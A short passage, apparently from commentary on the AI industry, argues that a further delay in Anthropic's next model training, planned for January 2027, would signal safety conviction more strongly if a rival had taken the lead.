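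Legal caution and publicity explain a short pause after an accident well, but they would explain a long pause much less well if it continued while a rival took the lead. Anthropic plans to start training its next model in January 2027. If its safeguards aren't ready by then and OpenAI has released a better model, another delay by Anthropic would be stronger evidence of conviction than anything either company did in 2026.
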